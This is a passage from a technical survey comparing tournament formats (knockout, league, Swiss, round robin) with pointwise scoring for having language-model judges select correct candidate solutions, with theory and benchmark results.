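One bad match can eliminate a candidate from a knockout. In the paper's second method, the league, each candidate instead meets K opponents drawn at random from the pool. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the method returns the candidate with the highest average score.

The league instead requires that, with probability s greater than zero, the generator produces a correct solution whose average win rate is at least Δ higher than that of every incorrect solution. The average is over opponents drawn from the generator, so common solutions count for more. Other correct solutions can have any win rate. Even a correct solution that meets the requirement can lose most of its matches against a particular incorrect one, if it wins enough against other opponents.

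The limit on failure is then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − s)^N + 2N · e^(−KΔ²/8) + 2N · e^(−(N − 1)Δ²/8)

The first term is the chance that the pool has no strong correct solution. The second accounts for the error from matching each candidate against only K opponents. The third accounts for the pool being a random sample of the generator's possible solutions, so even a full set of matches only estimates a candidate's true win rate. This formula is also very conservative, since with a margin of 0.2 the third term alone stays above 1 until there are about 1,600 candidates.

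Two examples in the paper show that neither assumption implies the other. In both, the generator writes the correct solution A 20% of the time, an incorrect solution B 20% of the time, and another incorrect solution C 60% of the time. When two copies of the same solution are compared, each wins half the time.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 40% |
| A beats C | 60% | 90% |
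| B beats C | 90% | 50% |
| Average win rate of A | 58% | 72% |
| Average win rate of B | 72% | 52% |
| Average win rate of C | 40% | 42% |

In the first example, A beats both incorrect solutions more often than not, so the knockout assumption holds. With one vote per match, the knockout returns A 35% of the time with 16 candidates and 64% with 1,024, approaching 100% as the number of candidates grows. But a large league returns B, which gets a high average from its many easy wins over C.

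In the second example, a large league returns A, but the knockout assumption fails because A usually loses to B. Tracking the three answers' shares from round to round shows that a knockout with 64 candidates still returns A 63% of the time, because A is good at eliminating C, which is very common at the start. In a larger knockout, C has almost disappeared after six rounds, so A mostly meets B from then on. The success rate drops to 49% with 1,024 candidates and keeps falling towards zero as more are added. Good results with a small tournament therefore don't guarantee that a larger one will do better.

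A league always chooses a correct candidate if the judge is right about every pair of a correct and an incorrect candidate. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves this for the case where every candidate meets every other once. Suppose b candidates are incorrect. Each correct candidate beats all of them, so it has at least b wins. An incorrect candidate can beat only the other incorrect ones, so it has at most b − 1 wins. The candidate with the most wins must therefore be correct, however the judge decides the remaining matches.

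### Experiments

Chen and colleagues tested both methods mainly on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a mixture in which each model produced half of the candidates and half of the votes. They compared each pair four times, twice in each order to limit position bias. They tested GPT-4o and the reasoning model QwQ-32B on a smaller subset, GPQA-diamond, with two comparisons per pair.

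| Generator and judge | Test | One candidate | Knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen mixed | GPQA | 45% | 55% with 64 candidates |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA-diamond | 60% | 72% with 16 candidates |

The mixture did better than either model alone in large tournaments, and the paper gives a simple reason. Suppose one model has p = 0.2 and q = 0.7 on a problem, while the other never solves it and judges it by guessing. On a second problem, their roles are reversed. Each model alone meets the assumptions on only one problem, but an even mixture meets them on both, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.6.

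With the same number of candidates, the knockout beat majority voting for every choice of model except Llama alone. It also used more model calls, because voting needs no comparisons. But for the mixture, a knockout of 8 candidates, which takes at most 40 model calls, was more accurate than a vote among 64. For QwQ-32B, a knockout of 4 beat a vote among 16.

Even with these gains, accuracy stays far below 100% because many questions don't meet the assumptions. The researchers therefore estimated p and q for each GPQA question from the mixture's tournaments, and kept the questions where some but not all of the candidates were correct and the estimated q was above 0.5. On these questions, new tournaments raised accuracy from 55% to 80%. Keeping only questions with an estimated q above 0.6 or 0.7 brought accuracy closer to 100%.

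Using new runs was important because otherwise the filter could have selected questions on which the judge had been lucky. The test supports the theory's main prediction that a knockout helps where the judge beats chance. It doesn't test the stronger assumption about every pair, because the estimated q is a weighted average over only the matches that took place.

The gains also varied by subject. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, all three choices of model improved well on engineering questions as the tournaments grew, but on philosophy Llama improved more than the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model judging two engineering solutions can check them against each other step by step, but that comparing answers helps little when they depend on facts the model lacks.

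The league did about as well as the knockout. With the mixture and 16 candidates, it raised accuracy on GPQA from 45% to 53%. It did almost as well when each candidate met only four or five of the other 15.

Because of the cost, the researchers ran each combination of model and test only once and reported no error bars. A tournament of 64 solutions contains two tournaments of 32, four of 16 and so on, so the figures for smaller tournaments average several results. The figure for the largest tournament in each series comes from a single run.

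The experiments don't include direct best-of-N scoring as a baseline because, according to the paper, an outside verifier or reward model would add variation and make a fair comparison difficult. That is a reasonable objection to a separate reward model, but the model that compared the candidates could also have scored them one at a time, which would have kept the judge the same. Without that test, the results show that a knockout can beat a single attempt and usually a vote, but not that comparing candidates is better than scoring them.

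### Errors that vary and errors that persist

Computer scientists studied tournaments with unreliable comparisons long before language models. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) asked how many comparisons it takes to find the largest of N items. They assumed that each comparison is right with a probability above one half, and that errors are independent even when the same two items are compared again.

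Feige and colleagues found a schedule that resembles the American basketball playoffs, with one comparison per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. Half of all matches are in the first round, so extra comparisons there add far more to the total than extra comparisons in the final. The whole tournament takes fewer than three comparisons per item, however many items there are. The more obvious method, repeating every comparison often enough to make any mistake unlikely, takes more repetitions per match as N grows. The schedule can be made as reliable as desired by repeating each match more times, by a factor that depends only on the acceptable chance of failure. Feige and colleagues also proved that no method can reduce the number of comparisons by more than a constant factor.

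The same schedule would improve the result in the earlier example, with p = 0.2, q = 0.7 and 16 candidates. Using one, three, five and seven votes in successive rounds takes 37 comparisons and succeeds about 72% of the time, whereas using three votes in every match takes 45 comparisons and succeeds 69% of the time.

Later work extended the knockout to judges whose accuracy depends on the pair. *Maximum Selection and Ranking Under Noisy Comparisons* presents a modified knockout that finds an item close to the best, again with the fewest comparisons possible up to a constant factor. It assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The theory of Chen and colleagues doesn't require this assumption. In their first example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60%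 of the time, and the knockout still works.

All the results that rely on repeated votes need the errors to vary from one vote to the next. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, studied the case where asking about the same pair again always returns the same verdict, as in a football league where each pair of teams has played once. If the verdicts are noisy, nobody can expect to recover the true order, because the only direct evidence about two neighbouring teams is one unreliable result. The ranking that best fits the results still places each of n teams within a constant multiple of log n positions of its true rank. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, proved that no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error, except by a constant factor. When fewer than a quarter of verdicts are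 wrong, their algorithm achieves this bound in about the time ordinary sorting takes.

Choosing a correct solution is easier than sorting. If a fifth of a large pool is correct, a candidate can be many places below its rightful position and still be correct. Fixed errors do no extra harm to a knockout with one vote per match, because no two candidates meet twice. If errors on different pairs are independent, the round-by-round rule still applies, with q as the share of pairs that the judge gets right. The example with q = 0.7 still ends at 53%, and more candidates still help, but taking five votes per match no longer raises the result to 78%.

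The judge's errors on different pairs may not be independent. If several incorrect candidates contain the same persuasive mistake, a judge that misses it in one match will probably miss it in others.

Language-model judges are closer to the case of fixed errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had judges vote several times on the same pairs, with enough randomness for the votes to differ. They measured the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they always agree. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because a single vote was right less than half the time, five independent votes should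 have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

Yang and colleagues also tested a formula that predicts a jury's accuracy from the accuracy of one vote and the correlation between votes. Its typical error was under one percentage point, while assuming independence gave errors of eight or nine points. In the example with q = 0.7, if the correlation is also 0.7, five votes raise the accuracy of a match only to about 0.71, instead of the 0.84 expected from independent votes. The tournament then succeeds 54% of the time, barely more than with one vote.

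The experiments by Chen and colleagues also suggest this. Comparing each pair more than twice with a single model, or more than four times with the mixture, made little difference. They attribute this mainly to the judge's answers having very little randomness, so two comparisons were enough to cover both orders of the candidates, and four to cover both orders with both models. The experiments therefore left largely untested the benefit of adding many votes, which the exponential limit depends on. With four votes and 64 candidates, the formula allows a failure rate as high as 81% even for a perfect judge.

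Using different judges reduces the overlap between their errors but doesn't eliminate it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By their estimate, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Errors overlapped more among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

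Changing the question can also help. The aspect-wise tournaments described earlier use one model as the judge but ask it about five aspects of a solution, such as its logic or its handling of special cases. For comparison, the same model also judged each match with a general question about which solution was better. These are the results for eight candidates from GPT-5.2, with the smaller GPT-5 mini as judge:

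| Votes in each match | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general verdict | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% |
| Five general verdicts | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% |
| Five verdicts on different aspects | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% |

Repeating the general question added 0.7 to 3.2 points, while asking five different questions added 4.7 to 16. With candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro, repetition added 0.7 to 2.2 points and the five questions added 3.3 to 7.5. Some of the gain from the five questions may come from better instructions, since this comparison did not include a test of each aspect alone against the general question. But the small gain from repetition is what one would expect if most of the judge's errors persist when the question is repeated.

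## Does comparing solutions beat scoring them one by one?

When the same judge chooses among the same candidates, comparing solutions usually works better than scoring them one by one, but seeing two solutions together is rarely the only difference between the methods. The tournament may also combine the verdicts well, or the judge may run more often or get a better question. In PairJudge RM's controlled test, the pairwise judge led a scoring judge with matched training by less than a point.

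### What a second solution adds

Language models often miss an error when they read a solution on its own, but can identify it once they know where to look. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, argue that a second solution shows the model where to look, because an error probably lies where the two solutions disagree.

Singh and colleagues give an example from Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when it drew empty text. Two of the eight candidate patches added the same one-line check, but one of them left the next line unindented, so the check didn't control it. The judge ranked the broken patch first when it scored the patches separately, but picked the working one when it compared them.

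When a judge scores solutions separately, the scores also bunch at the top of the scale, a problem called score saturation. In one of Singh and colleagues' programming problems, the judge gave 12 of 16 candidates 10 out of 10. Only three of those 12 were correct, and another correct program got only 3. The program selected by score gave the right output on small examples but was too slow for large ones. Comparing the candidates instead led to the selection of a program with a faster method.

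In another problem, 14 of the 16 programs worked and 15 got full marks. A random choice among those 15 would have been right 93% of the time, but ties went to the first program on the list, which was the broken one. On a third problem, all 16 got full marks and the first on the list was the only correct one, so scoring won by luck. Because the order is arbitrary, this rule does about as well as a random choice over many problems, but single examples are weak evidence about which method is better.

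### How much of the gain comes from ties

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave judges pairs of programs for the same problem, one that passed every test and one that failed. The judges either compared the two programs or scored each one separately from 1 to 5. When they scored the programs separately, about half of the pairs tied.

Counting ties as failures makes scoring look worse than it is, because someone who had to choose could toss a coin. The fifth column below adds half of the ties to the pairs ranked correctly:

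| Judge | Working program scored higher | Failing program scored higher | Tied | Accuracy with a coin toss | Accuracy when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 11.4% | 49.2% | 64.1% | 74.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1% | 31.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% | 67.1% |

For QwQ-32B, breaking tied scores with a coin toss closes 23 points of the 31-point gap between scoring and comparison. With ties broken this way, comparison still leads by 3 to 11 points for eight of the ten judges tested both ways, and by more than 20 for the other two. One of those two, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored the failing program above the working one more often than the reverse, so the scoring instructions may have suited it badly. For the J1 judges described earlier, breaking ties with a coin toss brought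 the pointwise judge level with the pairwise one.

Comparing beat scoring by a larger margin on general requests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. When GPT-5 scored each response on a scale from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of the pairs. When it compared the two responses directly, it tied 3.9% of the pairs. With each tie counted as half right, its agreement with the reference labels was 60.5% when scoring and 80.6% when comparing.

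The judge could often choose between responses to which it had given the same score. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the responses directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its choices matched the labels. The labels are only a proxy for quality, and 500 of the 7,000 pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad response.

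### Finer scores without comparison

If coarse scores are the problem, finer scores may solve it without any comparisons. GenRM already did this by averaging over 32 rationales. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes a method that takes less compute, which is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives 60% probability to a score of 5 and 40% to a score of 4, the result is 4.6. In that paper, these averaged scores tended to be more accurate than scores derived from prompted comparisons, and they took less compute. Comparisons did help when the researchers fine-tuned the models. The task was to rate texts for qualities such as negativity in advertisements, so the result may not carry over to checking solutions.

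Zhao and colleagues used averaging on a much larger scale for reasoning problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then checked the promising ones 50 times each. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was correct. A solution's score was the share of its checks that ended in a yes.

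Fine-grained scores can identify a rare correct solution. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The correct solution scored 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best-scoring wrong answer and 0.36 for the most common answer.

Comparison came in only when the three best candidates scored within five percentage points of one another and disagreed on the final answer. The model then compared each pair 100 times, and the candidate with the most wins was the final choice. These are the numbers of problems solved with and without that last step:

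| Test | Problems | Majority voting | Averaged scores | Averaged scores, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench, mathematics | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench, reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On the reasoning problems and AIME, averaged scores produced most of the improvement over voting. On MATH, they did slightly worse than voting, and the improvement came from the comparisons. Scores there still bunched at the top after 50 checks, with the three best candidates averaging nearly 0.9. Extra compute probably doesn't explain the gain from comparing, because the comparisons added about 300 judgments to the thousands already made. But each figure comes from a single run, and the gain on MATH was ten problems out of 500.

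Zhao and colleagues also built a small benchmark from hard cases left over from these experiments. Each case has a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. A judge either sees one response at a time and accepts or rejects it, or sees both and picks the correct one.

The two tasks look hard to compare, but there is a simple way to do it. Suppose we use the separate verdicts to choose between the two responses. If the judge accepts only one, we take that one, and if it accepts both or neither, we toss a coin. The chance of choosing correctly is then

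accuracy = (share of correct responses accepted + share of incorrect responses rejected) / 2

This holds even if the judge's errors on the two responses are related. Applying it to the published results gives the fourth column:

| Judge | Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses rejected | Choosing from separate verdicts | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
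| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 80.0% |

Comparing solutions worked much better than scoring them one by one for one model, clearly worse for another, and made almost no difference for the other three. All five models date from 2024, and the cases were unusually hard, but the result shows that seeing a second solution doesn't help every judge.

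### Rating two solutions together

V1-Infer, Singh and colleagues' selection procedure, keeps the ratings but gives them in pairs. The model sees two of its own solutions and rates each from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie. A clear win counts for more than a narrow one:

weight = |rating A − rating B| / 9, with a minimum of 0.1

A candidate's overall score is its weighted win rate:

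score = sum of (weight × result) / sum of weights

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose a candidate beats one opponent 9 to 2 and loses to another 6 to 7. The weights are 0.78 and 0.11, so its weighted score is 0.78/0.89, or about 0.88. Its unweighted win rate would be 0.5.

The procedure first compares every candidate with at least two others. It then follows the Swiss system, which chess organisers use to pair players with similar records. It sorts the candidates by score and pairs each with a close neighbour, since comparing a strong candidate with a weak one would reveal little. When several neighbours are equally close, it prefers one that it hasn't yet compared with the candidate. It then updates the scores and repeats until it reaches its comparison limit. For 16 candidates, the limit was 16, 32 or 48 comparisons, out of 120 possible pairs.

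V1-Infer keeps candidates in after they lose a match and chooses the one with the highest score at the end, so it is not a knockout. Its results are evidence for comparing solutions, but they don't show whether a bracket is a good way to do it.

The baseline used the same model, the same candidates and the same scale, but rated each candidate alone:

| Test | Model | Candidates | Rated separately | V1-Infer |
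|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | GPT-OSS-20B | 16 | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| CodeContests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16 | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 28.3% | 33.3% |

SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real issues from Python projects. The judge saw only each issue's description and the proposed code changes, and could not run any code. Taking the first patch solved 26.3% of the issues. Separate ratings added two points to that, and comparison added seven. On LiveCodeBench-v5, V1-Infer led separate ratings by 8.6 points with GPT-OSS-20B and 4.3 with the Qwen model. On HMMT it led by 10.0 and 6.7 points, but these leads amount to only three and two of the 30 questions.

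Part of these gains may come from extra compute. The baseline rated each of the 16 candidates once, while V1-Infer could make up to 48 comparisons, so it averaged over several judgments of each candidate. Singh and colleagues also ran a test that gave each method 64 model calls. Scoring used 32 calls to generate candidates and 32 to rate them, while V1-Infer used 16 to generate candidates and 48 to compare them. With the Qwen model, scoring averaged about 33% on the coding tests and V1-Infer 45%.

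That test gave the scoring method more candidates to choose from, which doesn't help much if the judge already gives full marks to wrong ones. Rating each of the original 16 candidates three times and averaging the ratings would have been a closer match. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this could have reduced the difference.

The choice of opponents also mattered. On LiveCodeBench-v6, GPT-OSS-20B reached 76.3% with V1-Infer and 72.5% with random pairs. The gap is five problems out of 131, but it comes from the format alone, because both versions made 48 comparisons.

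### Asking about one aspect at a time

Guan and Du's *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* uses a true knockout, with the five-aspect vote described earlier. For mathematics, separate verifiers compare how the solutions handle units, use domain knowledge and treat special cases. A fourth verifier looks for mistakes, and a fifth compares overall quality and clarity, so not every aspect is narrow.

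Each verifier compares the pair in both orders and can output "no preference". If its choice depends on the order, its vote goes to one of the two solutions at random.

In one match, the problem was to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. Both solutions found eight arrangements for a fixed position of the 7. One gave eight as its answer, while the other multiplied by the seven possible positions and correctly answered 56. Four verifiers preferred the correct solution, and the one that checked units had no preference.

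Guan and Du tested the method with eight candidates per problem from three generators: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the small open model Qwen3-8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5 mini judged the others. The problems came from AIME, HMMT, Humanity's Last Exam and two chess tasks. In one chess task, the generator has to name a legal destination for a piece. In the other, it has to find the best move in a position, and a chess engine then evaluates its move in pawns.

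The knockout did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of generator and test. The exception was legal chess moves with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where majority voting got 99.0% and the knockout 98.7%, a difference of one problem. The knockout was also compared with a discriminative reward model and a method that could be called approval by aspect, in which the same five verifiers accept or reject each candidate on its own and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

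Approval by aspect is the most useful baseline because it uses the same judge and aspects as the knockout. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the knockout beat it in all ten cases, and in seven of them the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The three exceptions include both HMMT results. With five verifiers, approval has only six possible totals, so ties are likely, and some of the knockout's lead may come from breaking them.

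The table below adds the version of the knockout mentioned earlier, in which the judge answers a general question five times per match:

| Test and generator | Majority voting | Approval by aspect | Knockout, general question | Knockout by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| AIME, GPT-5.2 | 66.0% | 78.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 54.8% |
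| HMMT, GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 36.6% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 46.3% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2 | 12.0% | 12.7% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Legal chess moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Legal chess moves, GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 62.0% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Best chess moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.166 |
| Best chess moves, GPT-5.2 | 1.866 | 1.856 | 1.519 | 1.982 |

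The knockout with a general question did worse than approval by aspect in nine of the ten cases, despite using more compute, and it beat majority voting in only four. With eight candidates, a knockout has seven matches. Each match takes five votes in each order, so the knockout needs 70 judgments, each on two solutions, while approval needs 40 judgments, each on one.

In the eight cases measured in percent, what the judge was asked mattered more than whether it judged one solution or two at a time. On average, switching from the general question to the aspects within a knockout added 6.3 points, while switching from approval to a knockout with the same aspects added 3.6.

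Comparison alone may still help. The experiment didn't test a fourth combination, in which the judge answers a general question five times about each solution on its own. If that had scored 25% on HMMT with GPT-5.2, comparison would have added about six points for a general question, but if it had scored 35%, comparison would have lowered the score. The results do show that a knockout can lose to pointwise scoring when the scoring uses better questions.

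The full method kept its advantage in other conditions. Guan and Du varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16, and in eight of the ten cases the aspect-based knockout matched or beat both voting and approval at every number. Adding verifiers raised accuracy for both approval and the knockout. The knockout also led when one small model both wrote and judged the candidates. With GPT-5 mini on HMMT, voting scored 25.8%, approval 29.0% and the knockout 35.5%.

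Asking separate questions also lets a user change what counts as better. When Guan and Du added a sixth verifier that preferred concise solutions and gave it three votes, the chosen AIME solutions became 13% shorter for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% shorter for GPT-5.2. Across all the weights they tried, adding this verifier reduced the number of correct answers on AIME or HMMT by at most three.

### How much the bracket matters

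A knockout's result depends partly on the draw. Guan and Du repeated each tournament with five random draws, and the results usually varied by two to four percentage points. On HMMT with GPT-5.2, accuracy ranged from 36.6% to 40.9% and averaged 38.1%. The main result of 39.8% therefore came from a slightly lucky draw. On average, the knockout led approval by 1.5 points rather than 3.2, and with the worst draw the two methods tied.

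The draw matters less when several candidates are correct, because if one is eliminated, the others remain. It also matters less when the judge is accurate and consistent. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner may depend on how the candidates are paired. Individual verifiers avoided these cycles in 89% to 98% of the groups of three candidates, and the majority vote of five verifiers usually picked a correct candidate over an incorrect one.

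Guan and Du also compared tournament formats on the chess tasks. Double elimination, where a candidate is eliminated after two losses, and a Swiss tournament gave much the same results as the knockout. For legal moves by GPT-5.2, the knockout got 70.0%, the Swiss tournament 70.3% and double elimination 72.3%. For best moves by the same model, the knockout did slightly better than the other two.

Comparing every candidate with every other one made a bigger difference. On the legal-move problems, choosing the candidate with the most wins across all 28 matches between eight candidates raised accuracy to 75.7%, while a perfect selector would have reached 80%. The judge was right in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect candidate. If only one of the eight candidates is correct and its matches are independent, it wins the three matches needed to win a knockout about 68% of the time.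 When every candidate faces every other, it can lose a match and still finish with the most wins.

So the knockout left open more than half of the remaining gap that better use of the same judge could close. The full round gained 5.7 points, more than the average gain from replacing approval with a knockout, but it took four times as many matches. Guan and Du ran this check on only one generator and one task.

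### Judges tested on many tasks

The developers of V1-Infer and the aspect-based knockout tested their own methods. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested ten existing judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and instruction following. Each judge chose among ten responses from the same generator: a greedy response, made by always taking the most probable next token, and nine random samples.

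Judges that could compare did so for all 45 pairs, and the response with the most wins was the final choice. Judges that could rate single responses gave each one a score from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues measured how much a judge helped as

helpfulness = (judge's result − greedy result) / (perfect selector's result − greedy result)

If the greedy responses are right 60% of the time, a perfect selector would get 80%, and the judge gets 64%, the judge's helpfulness is 0.2. A negative value means the user would do better to skip the judge and return the greedy response.

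Comparing responses did better than rating them one by one on seven of the eight datasets. Judges rated far too leniently, often giving a large share of the ten responses a 4 or a 5, and the most lenient judges consistently gave all ten the same high rating. Zhou and colleagues averaged over tied responses instead of counting ties as errors, so comparison's lead wasn't just the result of penalizing ties. But 45 comparisons use much more compute than ten ratings, and this experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from comparing and how much from the extra compute.

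Even with comparison, the judges helped only modestly. The best judge had an average helpfulness of 0.177, against 0.113 for the best discriminative reward model. Judges helped most with instruction following and somewhat with mathematics, but their helpfulness on code was mostly negative. On mathematics, judges about a tenth of the generator's size made results worse on average. No judge reliably beat majority voting on GSM8K or MATH. The few that clearly beat it had 70 billion parameters and did so mainly with weaker generators.

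These judges were built before reasoning models became common, and newer models are much better at judging code. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the working program in 82% of pairs. A stricter test used problems with five candidates and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 82% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of the time on its own programs. A knockout is less strict because the winner isn't compared with every other candidate, but the gap shows how much the result depends on which model wrote the solutions.

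Landesberg found that a large gain on pairs may not carry over to larger sets. When GPT-5 chose between two responses, comparing them instead of scoring each one raised its recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a model achieves. With four responses per prompt, an exploratory analysis also favoured comparison (51.3% against 20.7%), but almost none of the prompts had results for all six pairs. When Landesberg had the models compare every pair and accounted for the tokens used, comparison did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1 mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

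## Other tournament formats and the cost of verification

Landesberg's result suggests that comparing every pair of candidates can take more compute and time than it is worth. Both depend on how often the judge runs and how much text it reads and writes each time. The time also depends on how many runs have to wait for earlier results.

### The cost of judging 16 candidates

Pointwise scoring takes one call to the judge per candidate, so 16 candidates take 16 calls, which can all run at once. A knockout takes 15 matches, in rounds of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A round robin, in which every candidate meets every other, takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 matches. Round-robin matches don't depend on each other's results, so all 120 can run at once with enough processors.

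The Swiss system, which V1-Infer adapts, and double elimination lie between the knockout and the round robin. In double elimination, a candidate that loses once moves to a second bracket. The winner of that bracket then has to beat the unbeaten candidate twice to win the tournament. According to *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, double elimination takes between 2(N − 1) and 2N − 1 matches, and a Swiss tournament takes N/2 matches in each of log₂ N rounds.

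| Format, 16 candidates | Judge calls | Calls if each pair is judged in both orders | Solutions read, one order | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 16 | – | 16 | 1 |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| Double elimination | 30 or 31 | 60 or 62 | 60 or 62 | 8 or 9 |
| Swiss | 32 | 64 | 64 | 4 |
| Round robin | 120 | 240 | 240 | 1 |

Judging each pair in both orders to limit position bias doubles the number of calls and the amount of text the model reads, but it adds no rounds because the two calls can run in parallel.

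Suppose that each solution has 1,000 tokens and each rationale 2,000. Writing the 16 solutions takes 16,000 tokens. Scoring each solution once reads 16,000 tokens and writes 32,000. A knockout in both orders reads and writes 60,000 tokens each, and a round robin in both orders reads and writes 480,000 each. Pointwise scoring takes little compute only with few rationales per solution. With GenRM's usual 32, it takes 512 calls, more than twice as many as the round robin in both orders.

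A model usually reads faster than it writes, because it can process a prompt's tokens together but has to write its own one at a time. Reading can still account for a large part of the computation. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier checks the steps of a solution and either certifies the answer or declines to. The procedure was equivalent to sampling about 8 solutions when counting only the tokens written, and 19 when counting the tokens read as well. Each call also has to read the problem again. That adds little for a line of algebra, but in *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tests verifiers on questions about videos, the model has to process the video again.

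### After one mistaken verdict

In a knockout, a single mistake by the judge can eliminate the only correct candidate. To see what the other formats gain from their extra matches, suppose exactly one of 16 candidates is correct and the judge prefers it with probability 0.9 in each of its matches, independently of the other matches. When two incorrect candidates meet, each wins with probability 0.5.

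| Format | Matches | Chance that the correct candidate finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 15 | 66% |
| Swiss, four rounds | 32 | 66% |
| Double elimination | 30 or 31 | 84% |
| Round robin | 120 | 96% |

The Swiss tournament does no better than the knockout here, even though it has twice as many matches. If candidates always meet opponents with the same record, exactly one of the 16 is unbeaten after four rounds, so a candidate with one loss can't finish first. The extra matches only improve the ranking of the others. This may be why the Swiss tournament and the knockout did almost equally well on the legal chess moves described earlier. Playing more rounds, or giving clear wins more weight as V1-Infer does, lets a candidate recover from a loss.

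Double elimination allows one loss, but a correct candidate that loses in the first round must then win eight matches in a row to finish first. In a round robin, a loss takes away only one of 15 possible wins. The correct candidate wins 13.5 matches on average and each incorrect one about seven, so the correct candidate can usually still finish first after two or three mistaken verdicts. The league described earlier is similar but needs fewer matches, because each candidate meets only some of the others.

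With pointwise scoring, a mistake affects only one candidate's score, but a mistake about any of the 16 candidates can change the result. If the judge either accepts or rejects each candidate and is right 90% of the time, it accepts an average of 1.5 of the 15 incorrect ones. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates returns the correct one 46% of the time. More finely graded scores would break many of these ties.

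Extra matches help less when the judge makes the same error in many of them. If several incorrect candidates share a mistake that the judge fails to detect, a correct candidate that loses to five of them will often lose the round robin too.

### Formats tested in training

The most direct tests of tournament formats come from reinforcement learning, where a tournament ranks a model's attempts at a task and the ranks become rewards. These tests measure how well the trained model performs, which depends on more than the accuracy of the rankings.

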